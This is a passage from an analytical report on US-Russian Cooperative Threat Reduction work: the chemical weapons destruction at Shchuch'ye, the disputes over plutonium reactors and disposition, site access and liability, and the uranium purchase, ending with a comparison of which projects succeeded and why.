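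In November 2007 the United States and Russia agreed that a Russian agency would take over hiring the remaining subcontractors, while the Defense Department paid the bills and Parsons checked the quality of the work. Russia also agreed to cover any cost above the $1.0392 billion that the department had already promised. This last term was probably the most important, because it gave Russia a financial reason to keep prices down. Previously, the Russian government had controlled the list of bidders while the United States paid what they charged.

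GAO credits the review with avoiding about $300 million in U.S. costs, but some of those costs may have moved to Russia.

The plant opened in 2009, and Russia ran it. Interfax (2015) reported in October 2015 that the plant had finished destroying the depot's weapons that year. Later in the decade, Russia planned to use the site to treat toxic waste left over from the destruction, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (2017).

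In 1999, GAO calculated that a pilot plant at Shchuch'ye, opening in 2006 and destroying 500 tonnes a year, would need until 2017 to finish. The actual plant opened later but finished sooner, averaging roughly 900 tonnes a year. The most likely reason is the second destruction building, which Russia added largely with its own money. Russia had budgeted about $144 million for the site by 2006, including roads and utilities. Canada had committed $89 million to the site, and Britain had committed $141 million to Shchuch'ye and other sites. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American charity, offered $1 million for a railway bridge.

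The Shchuch'ye plant opened too late to serve as a pilot. Four other Russian destruction plants had already opened by the end of 2008, according to Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons*. GAO concluded in 2006 that the delays at Shchuch'ye led Russia to start destroying weapons elsewhere.

### The last plutonium reactors

By 1992 the Soviet Union and then Russia had shut down ten of their thirteen reactors for producing weapons plutonium. The other three also supplied heat and electricity to the closed cities around them, so Russia could not simply switch them off. Under an agreement signed on 23 September 1997, the United States would pay to modify the reactors so that they stopped making weapons-grade plutonium but still heated the cities.

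Nobody ever modified the reactors. In 2003 the two governments amended the agreement, and the United States promised to help build fossil-fuel power plants to replace them. The Energy Department took over responsibility for the American side from the Defense Department. The reactors shut down between 2008 and 2010, up to thirteen years after the first agreement.

The final bill is hard to compare with any early estimate because the plan changed and the United States ended up paying for something quite different. One measure of the delay is the amount of plutonium extracted from the three reactors' fuel since 1997, which Kovchegin estimates at 15 tonnes, more than half as much as Russia put in the Mayak store. Russia promised not to use the extracted plutonium in weapons.

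For this project, the two governments did agree on inspections of closed reactors in both countries, and Americans could also monitor the new Russian plutonium. Reciprocity may have made this easier to accept than the proposals for Mayak. Russia also had less to hide, because the plutonium had never been part of a warhead and its shape revealed nothing.

### Ordinary delays and rivalry

The United States also fell behind in destroying its own chemical weapons, a programme with no foreign partner. In early 1999 the Army planned to finish by 2004. By April 2006 the Defense Department had announced that it would miss even the extended treaty deadline of 2012, by which time it expected to have destroyed only about 66 percent of the stockpile. Russia planned in 2005 to destroy all its chemical weapons by 2012, but finished in September 2017. A three-year delay at Shchuch'ye looks normal by comparison.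 Chemical weapons plants are difficult to build and test, and local people often object to them.

Many of the individual problems could have affected the construction of a power station in any country. They include early estimates based on little design work, optimistic schedules, late permits, bankrupt contractors and poor accounting. Mayak's redesign could also have happened on such a project, although a client paying its own architects might have been more reluctant to change the design.

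Other problems arose because the United States was paying for work on a rival's weapons. Russia had military reasons to withhold the specifications of its shells and the shape of its plutonium parts. Congress could hold back money for Shchuch'ye because of Russia's biological weapons activities, which were unrelated to the plant. These causes probably account for most of the two years that the Mayak store stood empty and part of the two-year delay before construction started at Shchuch'ye.

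The effect on cost is easier to see at Mayak, where the American share more than doubled while the expected cost of the full store rose by a quarter. Many construction projects have a partner who runs out of money, but Mayak was unusual because the United States feared the consequences of leaving the building unfinished, and Russia knew it.

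## How did law and politics stop work that had been agreed?

The two governments finished the facilities at Mayak and Shchuch'ye after years of argument. Elsewhere, legal and political disputes stopped work, sometimes for months and eventually for good. Work could stop because the American President declined to certify that Russia had met the conditions in US law, because negotiators failed to agree on who would pay for an accident, or because Russian ministries refused to open their sites. The umbrella agreement also had an end date, after which the Americans needed Russia's consent to continue.

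### Certification

The 1991 law required the President to certify that each recipient state was "committed to" six things. The state had to:

- invest substantially in dismantling its own weapons
- forgo military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replace the weapons it destroyed
- keep material from dismantled warheads out of new ones
- help the United States to verify the destruction of weapons
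- comply with arms control agreements
- respect human rights, including the protection of minorities

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress expected the President to use his judgement. A state could be committed to a policy it had not yet carried out, and the law did not define a substantial investment or excessive modernisation.

Flexibility in certifying Russia kept the programme going for several years. The Clinton administration doubted Russia's compliance with its agreements on chemical and biological weapons, but certified it because President Yeltsin had verbally assured them that he would resolve these doubts. In April 2002 the George W. Bush administration, using the same information, announced that it could not certify Russia. One of its concerns was that Russia's declaration of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons might be incomplete.

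Because of American doubts about Russia's biological weapons, the Defense Department could no longer sign new contracts, and many projects stalled. The suspension, which GAO dates from January to August 2002, slowed a project to put fences and alarms around Russian laboratories to prevent the theft of dangerous pathogens.

The administration wanted the programme to continue, so it asked Congress for the power to waive the conditions. The Senate proposed a permanent waiver and the House a one-year waiver, and they settled on three years. The chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye had its own conditions and needed a separate waiver. When the three years ended in 2005, Congress made the general waiver permanent, although the President still had to submit one each year if he could not certify that Russia met the conditions. The Congress that sat in 2007 and 2008 repealed the six conditions.

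Bush officials had argued that combining conditions with waivers let the United States hold Russia to a high standard, because the President could refuse a waiver if Russia behaved badly. Some members of Congress wanted to limit the waivers because they thought Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran and its military modernisation mattered more than the aid. Others replied that securing the weapons should come first, whatever Russia was doing elsewhere.

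The budget record gives little evidence that the conditions also helped the programme by making it easier for sceptical members to vote for it. In fiscal year 1996, with the conditions in force, a House committee tried to cut the President's request almost in half, and Congress settled on a smaller cut. For fiscal year 2008, the Congress that repealed the conditions authorised $428 million, $80 million more than the President had requested. Congress exceeded the request again in each of the next two years.

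This comparison isn't conclusive, because by 2008 the programme was well established and the attacks of September 2001 had led more people to see it as a defence against terrorism. The conditions may have won some votes in the 1990s, when the House was more hostile. But the conditions helped the programme only while Presidents interpreted them generously. Once a President applied them strictly, they stopped the work for about eight months, and Congress responded by loosening them.

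### Liability

The 1992 umbrella agreement protected American companies from liability. Without that protection, an accident with nerve agent or plutonium could have left them fighting claims in Russian courts for far more than their fees. Russia later objected that the protection was too broad and wanted contractors to be liable, at the very least, for accidents caused by sabotage.

The dispute affected the Energy Department first, because it needed new agreements for some of its programmes. In July 2003 the Bush administration announced that the Nuclear Cities Initiative would close by the end of the year because the two governments could not agree on liability. For the same reason, it said it would sign no further contracts in 2004 for disposing of Russian plutonium.

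American negotiators were reluctant to compromise on plutonium partly because the umbrella agreement was due to expire in June 2006, and they feared that any concession would set a precedent for the renewal talks. By mid-2005, however, both governments could see that an unresolved dispute over plutonium might also prevent the renewal. The United States would then be unable to award new contracts under the agreement.

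The contractors were more flexible on liability than their government. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies in the plutonium programme reportedly said they would accept liability for sabotage. They recognised that this could expose them to the Russian legal system, but suggested that a separate treaty or changes to Russian law could deal with the problem.

The two governments reached a compromise at the G8 summit in Gleneagles, Scotland, in July 2005. The United States would stop insisting on complete liability protection in future contracts, and a separate process would deal with cases of sabotage. In June 2006 they extended the umbrella agreement only days before it expired. Existing projects kept their full protection, but contractors on new projects could be liable in some circumstances. The governments did not sign the liability protocol for the plutonium agreement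 until 15 September 2006, according to Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025).

The American fear of a precedent was justified, since Russia won a similar concession in the larger agreement. But the programme continued for another seven years under the new terms, so avoiding the concession does not seem to have been worth a three-year dispute. Closing the Nuclear Cities Initiative was probably a small loss, because it had created few jobs, but the delay to the plutonium programme was more serious.

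### Access

Before American officials could improve security at a building, they had to confirm what it contained and design a suitable system. Afterwards they had to check that Russian workers had installed the equipment properly and were using it. In March 2003 GAO published a review of this work, for which the Defense and Energy Departments had obligated $1.8 billion since 1992. The table summarises the results at about the end of 2002.

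| Type of site | Progress | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites and naval fuel stores | 85 of 110 buildings finished | Generally good |
| Nuclear weapons complex | 14 of 133 buildings finished | Refused at 74% of buildings |
| Navy warhead sites | Equipment installed at 33 of 36 sites | Good |
| Main warhead stores | Some outer fencing | Refused |
| Biological sites | Work done at 2 of 49 sites | Often refused |
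| Chemical weapons stores | Work well advanced at 2 of 7 sites | Good |

The most serious gap was in the nuclear weapons complex, where the ten closed cities held most of Russia's 600 tonnes of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. The Energy Department had helped to protect about 228 tonnes, or 38 percent, of this material. It had planned to begin preliminary work in fiscal year 2001 at the four plants where Russia assembles and dismantles warheads, but by January 2003 it had not started at any of them.

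In September 2001 the Energy Department and Russia's atomic ministry signed an agreement that was supposed to improve access. When GAO's auditors asked to visit two sites in July 2002, the ministry used the terms of that agreement to turn them away, and they had to meet the sites' managers elsewhere. One of the sites was a civilian fuel plant in Novosibirsk, where the department had been able to build a new storage building to replace nine dilapidated buildings.

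Meanwhile, after the September 2001 attacks, Congress had added $150 million to the budget for securing nuclear material, and the Energy Department had moved its target for finishing the work from 2010 to 2008. But the extra money did not get the department into the buildings, and most of the new spending in 2001 and 2002 went on other things, such as maintaining equipment, supporting guards and developing regulations. The department told GAO that the number of contracts it had signed showed progress. GAO replied that many contracts were small or had nothing to do with securing buildings, and that the department's own plan measured progress by the number of buildings and tonnes of material secured.

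Russia said it was protecting its national security, according to GAO's testimony to Congress that month. National security is a plausible reason for closing a warhead factory, but it doesn't explain why access varied so much between equally sensitive sites. The Russian Navy asked the Energy Department for help with its warheads in 1998 and then worked closely with it. The branch of the defence ministry that ran the main warhead stores accepted 123 kilometres of American fencing from 1997 but insisted on installing it without American help. By December 2002 it had put up about a third of the fencing.

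The Russian health ministry kept the Defense Department out of five biological institutes. American officials thought the ministry was worried that joining a security programme would amount to admitting that the institutes had worked on Soviet biological weapons. Nine Russian ministries and other bodies had authority over biological sites, and none could negotiate for all of them, so the department worked through the Moscow science centre instead. Russia had less reason to keep the Americans away from its chemical weapons stores, because it had already declared those weapons and allowed international inspectors to visit them.

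American policy also stopped work at some sites. In January 2003, new guidelines barred most assistance at bases where Russia kept warheads with their missiles or submarines, because the help might make Russian forces more effective. The Energy Department then gave up further work at many of the navy sites where it had already installed a first round of equipment.

Where Americans could not visit freely, they sometimes accepted photographs and videotapes taken before and after the work. In other cases, one member of the American team inspected the site, or the Russian director certified in writing that the work was complete. These substitutes made it easier for a dishonest or careless director to mislead the Americans, but they were probably still worth accepting when the alternative was to leave the material unprotected.

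Access improved sooner than GAO had expected. The Russian defence ministry had signed an access agreement in February 2003, and two years later Presidents Bush and Putin promised at a summit in Bratislava to speed up the work. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Energy Department had finished work on 92 buildings in the weapons complex by the end of 2006. In October 2007 the department finished work at 25 warhead sites belonging to Russia's missile forces, almost two years early.

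Some of the improvement began before Bratislava, and Congress was also adding money, so the presidents' promise was not the only cause. The figures may also overstate the department's progress. In 2006 it began measuring progress by the share of buildings instead of the share of material, although some buildings held several tonnes and others far less. In 2012 the Congressional Research Service still described large gaps in the protection of the weapons complex.

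### The end of the umbrella agreement

American spending on security in Russia was falling before the umbrella agreement expired in June 2013. For fiscal year 2013 the Energy Department requested $311 million for its main nuclear-security programme, down from about $570 million the year before, largely because it was finishing projects. The Defense Department had also begun to work outside the former Soviet Union, and by 2013 it was spending roughly as much there as inside it.

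The United States and Russia replaced the umbrella agreement with a narrower protocol to an existing international agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia, the Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme in the Russian Federation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the protocol let the two countries continue some joint work on nuclear security, while many of the original programme's projects wound down.

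Even this limited cooperation had nearly stopped by 2015, most likely because of the conflict over Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the United States responded with sanctions. Completed projects explain much of the earlier fall in spending, and the expiry of the umbrella agreement explains why many Defense Department projects closed. Neither fully explains the end of the nuclear-security work, because some of it was unfinished and could have continued under the new protocol.

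The Americans left some construction undone. In fiscal year 2012 the Energy Department planned to start full security upgrades at ten more buildings that stored or processed nuclear material. But much of its remaining work was training staff and replacing old equipment, which Russia could do itself if it chose to pay.

Russia had a poor record of maintaining the security systems that the department began installing in 1995. The department had assumed that Russia would maintain them, but Russian officials soon said they had no money. By 2001 the department planned to spend $171 million on warranties, operating procedures and training. Russia could afford much more by 2013, but once cooperation had ended, American officials had few ways to find out whether the alarms still worked.

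### Thirty-four tonnes each

In most of these programmes, the United States paid for work on Russia's weapons and had no matching duty to give up its own. But under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which the two governments signed in August and September 2000, each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium at roughly the same time as the other. American officials have said the plutonium could make up to 17,000 warheads, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Ρωσία εγκαταλείπει τη συμφωνία με τις ΗΠΑ για το πλουτώνιο*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters.

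The agreement still depended on the United States and its allies paying for a large part of Russia's work. Britain, France, Japan and other allies pledged $700 million. Congress appropriated $200 million for fiscal year 1999, but the Energy Department had still not spent most of it several years later.

The Congressional Research Service describes two permitted methods. A country could mix the plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and burn it in power stations, or immobilise it in a form that nobody could use for weapons and dispose of it permanently. Russia regarded plutonium as a valuable fuel and had little interest in throwing it away. Some American experts opposed using it in power stations at all, because other countries might cite the example and use civilian plutonium as cover for a weapons programme.

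The United States first planned to use both methods. After a review in 2001, the Bush administration decided that this would cost too much and chose MOX for nearly all of its plutonium. Congress provided $152 million for fiscal year 2003 to start building the necessary plants at Savannah River in South Carolina.

The liability dispute held up the Russian half. The Energy Department hoped to start construction in Russia in May 2005, but it had no signed liability agreement and missed the date. Congress then gave it $34 million of the $64 million it had requested for the following year. By the time the two governments signed the liability protocol, they disagreed about how to dispose of the plutonium. Russia now preferred to burn it in fast reactors, which can be set up to breed more plutonium than they consume. Many Americans thought paying for such reactors would undermine the purpose of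 the agreement.

In November 2007 the two sides announced a compromise that would let Russia burn some of its plutonium in fast reactors if it modified them to produce no more plutonium than they burned. Critics objected that this would make disposal much slower. The governments amended the agreement in 2010, and it came into force in 2011.

By then little of the promised American money was still available. The Obama administration requested $113 million for the Russian work in fiscal year 2011, but Congress did not appropriate it and provided only $1 million the following year.

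### The American change of method

According to the website Live in the Future, the Army Corps of Engineers estimated in 2016 that the American project would cost $17 billion and would not be finished until 2048, and Congress then cancelled it.

The Energy Department had already found another method, which was to dilute the plutonium with other material and bury it at a waste site in New Mexico. The department got permission for this in 2016 and sent the first material there in 2022, according to *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts. This method was also expensive, at about $19 billion over three decades by a government watchdog's 2019 estimate, Latitude Media reported. That figure is hard to compare with the $17 billion because the two estimates may not cover the same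 work.

Russia complained that the United States had switched to dilution without its approval. The change mattered because burning plutonium in a reactor alters its mix of isotopes, which makes what is left less suitable for weapons. Dilution leaves the isotopes unchanged, so a country with enough time and equipment could recover the plutonium. However, diluted and buried plutonium is much harder to use than a store of pure metal, and the original agreement had allowed a method that did not involve reactors.

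### Suspension and withdrawal

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the plutonium agreement in October 2016 with a decree that cited a threat to strategic stability from "unfriendly actions" by the United States. Russia's complaints included American sanctions, NATO's expansion and the change of method. A law in force from 31 October confirmed the suspension and set preconditions, according to RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement*.

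The suspension lasted nine years. On 8 October 2025 the lower house of the Russian parliament voted to withdraw from the agreement. The upper house approved the law on 22 October and Putin signed it five days later. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told members there had been a "fundamental change in circumstances". He also said that none of Russia's conditions for resuming the agreement could currently be met, according to TRT World's *Russia dumps plutonium disposition agreement with US*. The speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said Russia should have ended the agreement "long ago".

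By then the United States had stopped its own programme. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting surplus plutonium and offer it to companies as fuel for new kinds of reactor. The department's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) made an exception for its legal obligations to South Carolina, where it keeps some of the plutonium. On 21 October 2025, a day before the final vote in Moscow, the department invited companies to apply for 19.7 tonnes.

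The American justification was mainly economic. The government presented the plutonium as costly waste that could become a source of energy, and it expects companies to pay for processing the fuel. This is close to Russia's old view that plutonium was too valuable to bury.

In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) said that it had begun negotiations with five companies on 27 May. The talks cover less than half of the American plutonium surplus, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* puts at more than 50 tonnes. Live in the Future points out that nobody has yet built a licensed commercial reactor of the type needed. The department has left open the option of returning some of the plutonium to the dilution programme.

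Russia may still be bound by a unilateral promise, made in Putin's 2016 decree, not to use the plutonium covered by the agreement for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) argues that this ban is still in place. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) calls the promise's legal status unclear, although it appears to remain in force unless Putin or a successor issues a new decree. Russia could therefore change the policy without American consent.

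Each government can point to a failure by the other. If the agreement required Russia's approval for a new method, as Russia says, the United States broke it first. But Russia's conditions for returning included demands about sanctions and NATO, which have nothing to do with how best to dispose of plutonium. Ryabkov called the conditions impossible to meet, so a finished MOX plant would probably not have brought Russia back after 2016. It would still have removed one of Russia's reasons for leaving and destroyed some American plutonium in the meantime.

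### Could better management have saved cooperation?

The programme's management was better in 2013 than it had been ten years earlier. The Defense Department had reformed how it planned projects, and the Energy Department had met or beaten several deadlines. Russia still chose not to renew the umbrella agreement. It disliked the legal terms, and it also had more money and less need of foreign help, which better management could do little to change.

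The Americans could have offered a fairer division of liability earlier, since their own contractors were willing to accept one. A more balanced agreement might have been easier to renew in 2013. It seems much less likely that it would have survived 2014 intact, because the narrower agreement Russia had just accepted did not keep the work going.

Better management could have made a larger difference by finishing more work while relations were good. The plutonium agreement took 11 years to come into force, and Russia suspended it about five years later. Faster decisions on liability and reactor types would have given both countries more time to dispose of plutonium before the suspension. But the American plant was so far behind that settling the Russian disputes earlier would not have been enough.

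The damage from a political break also depends on the type of work. Russia can't reuse a missile that workers have cut up, but it can stop maintaining an alarm system, and it still has its 34 tonnes of plutonium.

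## What did the programme achieve, and what set the successes apart?

By June 2013, when the umbrella agreement with Russia expired, the CTR programme had completed much more work than it had abandoned. The table gives the figures for 31 May 2013 from the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), a running count that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) published. The first column covers the former Soviet states and Albania.

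| Item | Amount around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
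| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 906 |
| Chemical agent (tonnes) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 |

In a later summary, DTRA says that destroying 2,531 missiles deactivated "up to" 7,616 associated warheads. The agency therefore seems to have calculated the number of warheads from the missiles that carried them. The figure doesn't measure how many of the deactivated warheads were dismantled, since Russia never let Americans take part in dismantling them.

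The programme also improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and paid to move more than 600 trainloads of warheads to safer storage or to dismantlement plants.

### Cost and waste

The Congressional Research Service estimates that Congress appropriated about $2.4 billion to eliminate missiles, launchers, bombers and submarines. Of this, $1.8 billion was for Russia and $594 million for Ukraine. That is roughly $620,000 for each item eliminated, although the average combines submarines with much cheaper missiles.

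The two unused missile-disposal plants cost $195 million, or about 7 percent of the nearly $2.9 billion that the Defense Department had spent on the whole programme by May 2003. Adding all the early spending on defence conversion and three-quarters of the cost of the mostly empty Mayak store would bring the total to about a fifth of the department's spending. That figure overstates the waste, because it includes housing that officers lived in and a few businesses that worked.

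However, the remaining four-fifths was not necessarily well spent. Some of it may have paid for work that Russia would have done anyway.

### Would Russia have done it anyway?

In 1994 the Defense Department told Congress that Russia could not meet its START I obligations without American aid. The treaty limited the former Soviet states to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and gave them seven years to comply after it took effect.

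GAO thought the claim was overstated. The four states still had to eliminate about 530 missiles and bombers, but Russia's share was only about 200 if the others kept their promises. Russian officials said their country had already met the treaty's three-year limits and was nearly halfway to the seven-year ones. At that rate, Russia would finish in five years. It had been dismantling missiles under earlier treaties for decades, and it already owned equipment similar to what the Americans were offering.

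GAO reached a different conclusion about Ukraine and Kazakhstan, where American aid looked crucial.

The Defense Department replied that Russia could have managed alone if the Soviet Union had stayed intact, but the break-up had left equipment, materials and staff in the other new states. The department admitted that its equipment was "not sophisticated or unique", but said it would clear bottlenecks, especially at the shipyards that dismantled submarines. The department had also made Russian officials justify each item, and they had shown how the aid would let them destroy more weapons over the next two to three years.

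By the time GAO published its audit, programme officials had conceded that Russia did not need the aid to comply with START I. They argued instead that Russia would need help with the deeper cuts in START II. They also said the aid would speed up dismantling. Russian officials agreed but never said by how much.

The two sides argued again in 1995 over what the aid had achieved. The department pointed out that missiles carrying 2,825 warheads had been deactivated since the Soviet collapse. GAO replied that American aid had only begun to arrive in mid-1993, and that the department had not shown how many of those missiles it had helped to deactivate. The department also said that Russia was "today" cutting up bombers with American guillotine shears, but GAO found that nobody had used the shears yet. Defense officials eventually told GAO that it might be impossible to determine how many weapons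 the aid had helped to eliminate.

GAO had the better case on START I, but its judgement covers only part of what the programme later did. By 2013 the programme had counted more than 1,300 silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and bombers as eliminated. That is about two and a half times the 530 systems that GAO said the four states still had to eliminate, although the two counts may not cover the same period. GAO also assumed in its five-year projection that Russia would keep up its pace, and could not have foreseen the economic collapse of 1998.

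Russia probably would have scrapped many of these weapons eventually, because old submarines and missiles are expensive to keep. In 2013 it took over the remaining work. The aid therefore probably did more to speed up dismantling in Russia than to increase the final total. Speed still had some value, since a missile waiting for disposal needs guards and may leak fuel.

The case for the aid is strongest in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which received only about 27 percent of the money for eliminating strategic weapons. Even there, dismantling aid was only part of the bargain. Ukraine also received security assurances, and reactor fuel as compensation for the uranium in its warheads.

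### The "Effective" rating

In 2006 the White House budget office rated the CTR programme "Effective". *Detailed Information on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Assessment* records scores of 100 percent for purpose, planning and management, and 84 percent for results.

The assessors liked the programme's flexibility. Its agreements offered funding of "up to" a certain sum, and it could end a project if the recipient did not meet the conditions for the next phase. The department had moved more than $500 million between projects since 1994, and in 2004 it had withdrawn money from Kazakhstan because of poor cooperation. The spending limits dated from the programme's early years, but the conditions for each phase, which would have been useful at Votkinsk, came in only with the reforms after 2003.

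The rating is better evidence of good management than of the programme's effect on weapons. The rating's main measure of results was the number of missiles and launchers eliminated, and it included no estimate of how many Russia would have eliminated without help. The target was 4,299 by the end of 2012. By January 2014, the programme had eliminated 3,718, or 3,906 if bombers and submarines are included.

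### Buying weapons uranium

The largest reduction in nuclear material came from the American purchase of 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, agreed in February 1993. Russia had 20 years to dilute and deliver it. The Soviet Union had made more than 1,000 tonnes, according to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), an account by a senior State Department adviser.

Weapons uranium contains about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Russian plants diluted 500 tonnes of it to the 4 to 5 percent that power stations use and shipped the result to the United States. This produced more than 14,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). A report by the DoD Inspector General mistakenly describes the original 500 tonnes as low-enriched uranium.

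The American buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the government owned until 1998. The seller was Tenex, a company controlled by Russia's atomic ministry. The two had agreed most of the terms by May 1993, but Washington would not let USEC sign until there was an agreement on Ukraine's warheads. Ukraine wanted payment for the uranium in the 1,900 strategic warheads it was giving up. The United States therefore advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance in diluted uranium. USEC and Tenex signed on 14 January 1994, the day Ukraine committed to giving up the warheads.

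Two-thirds of the price was for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. GAO reports that USEC paid for the enrichment within 60 days of each delivery and then sold it to power companies, usually for more than it had paid. The purchase could therefore largely pay for itself. The remaining third was for the natural uranium that the fuel would otherwise have required, and this part caused most of the trouble.

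### Monitoring the dilution

American monitors visited three Russian facilities, where they watched parts of the process, checked inventory records and tested whether the uranium was weapons grade, according to GAO. The United States had spent $44 million on this monitoring by 1999. American plants that handled the fuel were also monitored. Thomas (2013), a presentation on the purchase, said monitoring at those plants would continue until the last of the Russian material had left.

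In 1999 the system still lacked several important measures, and Americans could not enter the plants where Russia took warheads apart. They could not prove that a particular batch of uranium had come from a weapon. Russia was protecting its warhead designs, as it was at Mayak, but the uncertainty did less harm here because weapons-grade uranium that has been diluted and burned in a reactor is no longer available for a bomb, whatever its origin.

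For the same reason, the common claim that the purchase eliminated 20,000 warheads is a conversion at 25 kilograms each. Nobody counted the warheads.

### Why deliveries stopped

American power companies usually bought natural uranium from a mining company and paid USEC to enrich it. When USEC supplied them with Russian fuel instead, it was left with their natural uranium. Under the contract, USEC had to pay Russia for this uranium only when it used or sold it. USEC had no use for it, and American trade rules prevented USEC from selling it.

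Those rules dated from a 1991 complaint by American uranium producers and enrichment workers about cheap Soviet imports. Under an October 1992 settlement, Russia could sell enrichment from weapons uranium without limit, but it could not make new sales of natural uranium while the American price was below $13 a pound. The price stayed well below that. A 1994 change let Russia sell uranium jointly with American producers, but few such sales took place.

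In 1996 Congress gave Russia ownership of the natural uranium and a share of the American market that would rise from about 4 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2009. Russia still struggled to sell the uranium, partly because prices were falling and it refused to sell below a minimum price. Tenex stopped deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999. An agreement in March 1999 then allowed Russia to take unsold uranium home.

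The table shows the deliveries that GAO recorded and USEC's payments for enrichment.

| Year | Weapons uranium due | Weapons uranium diluted | Paid to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 tonnes | 6.1 tonnes | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 tonnes | 12.0 tonnes | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 tonnes | 13.4 tonnes | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 tonnes | 19.1 tonnes | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 tonnes | 24.3 tonnes | $381 million |
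| 2000, to October | 30 tonnes for the full year | 27.9 tonnes | $443 million |

Three of the five stoppages up to 2000 were about natural uranium. Another followed the discovery of faulty shipping cylinders. The fifth came in May 2000, when Tenex feared that a Swiss company suing the Russian government would seize its payments. President Clinton protected the money by executive order the next month, and shipments resumed.

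By the end of 1999 Russia had diluted 75 tonnes, compared with the 50 tonnes due by then under the original contract. The two sides had raised the yearly amounts after signing, and Russia was 19 tonnes behind the new schedule.

### Why the purchase was completed

The last shipment of Russian fuel reached the United States on time, in December 2013. Over the life of the purchase, the fuel met about a third of American reactors' enrichment needs, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013).

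TASS's *Final batch of nuclear fuel under Russia-US program* quotes USEC's head giving some of the credit to the company's long-term contracts with power companies. Those contracts gave USEC a reason to keep buying. Russia lost income whenever it stopped deliveries, so it used stoppages to press for better terms and then resumed. Each shipment was also useful by itself, so a stoppage delayed the work by months, whereas a disposal plant destroys nothing until it is finished.

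The market solved only some of the programme's problems. Timbie describes how both governments intervened for years to reconcile the purchase with American trade law. Privatisation added another risk, because USEC now had to make a profit for its shareholders. In 1999 it considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million. The government did not pay, and USEC stayed, but GAO found that officials had no plan for replacing it.

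### Comparing successes and failures

The table compares the uranium purchase with eight other projects on five features that might explain the results. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Project | Result | Recipient wanted it | Payment on delivery | Simple task | Market for product | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium purchase | Completed | Yes | Mostly | Fairly | Yes | Yes |
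| Ukraine's missiles and silos | Mostly completed | As part of a wider deal | No | Fairly | No | Yes |
| Russian submarines | 33 dismantled | Yes | Yes | Fairly | No | Partly |
| Shchuch'ye chemical plant | Completed late | Increasingly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mayak store | Three-quarters empty | Yes | No | No | No | None to fill it |
| Krasnoyarsk fuel plant | Never used | Less after 1996 | No | No | Yes, for the untreated fuel | No |
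| Votkinsk motor plant | Never built | Moscow did, local people did not | No | No | No | No |
| Defence conversion | Few successes | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Plutonium disposition | Abandoned | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the recipient wanted the project for its own reasons. Russia wanted the income from its uranium, and Ukraine wanted what it had been promised in return for its warheads. But a government's interest can change, as it did at Krasnoyarsk, and a ministry in Moscow may want a plant that local people will not accept.

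Two of the three clearest successes used payment on delivery, and none of the failures did. The disposal of Ukraine's SS-24 missiles shows how this helps the donor. After the two governments failed to agree on how to destroy the rocket motors, Ukraine paid for its own plant to wash out the propellant with water, and the United States bought the empty cases. The United States also paid to store the motors, but it did not have to risk $100 million on a plant as it had at Votkinsk.

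Simple tasks generally went better. Workers already knew how to cut up missiles and submarines, while the disposal plants at Krasnoyarsk and Votkinsk used less familiar processes. The uranium purchase was technically fairly simple but still commercially complicated.

A market helps only if it rewards the outcome the donor wants. Russia could sell diluted uranium as reactor fuel, which gave it a reason to dilute its stocks. But it could also use heptyl, a rocket fuel, for paid launches, which gave it a reason to keep the heptyl away from the American plant.

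A legal obligation is the weakest predictor of whether a project succeeded. The plutonium agreement contained a firm obligation and still failed, and Russia interrupted uranium deliveries it had agreed to make. Treaty deadlines may have helped at Shchuch'ye, where Russia increased its own spending as they approached.

Nine cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially as they weren't a random sample. Auditors wrote most about projects in trouble, and these five features are easier to pick out once the results are known. The features also overlap, since payment on delivery, for example, can create the interest that a recipient would otherwise lack. Even so, the pattern gives donors a good reason to ask what the recipient gains by finishing and loses by stopping.

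### After Russia

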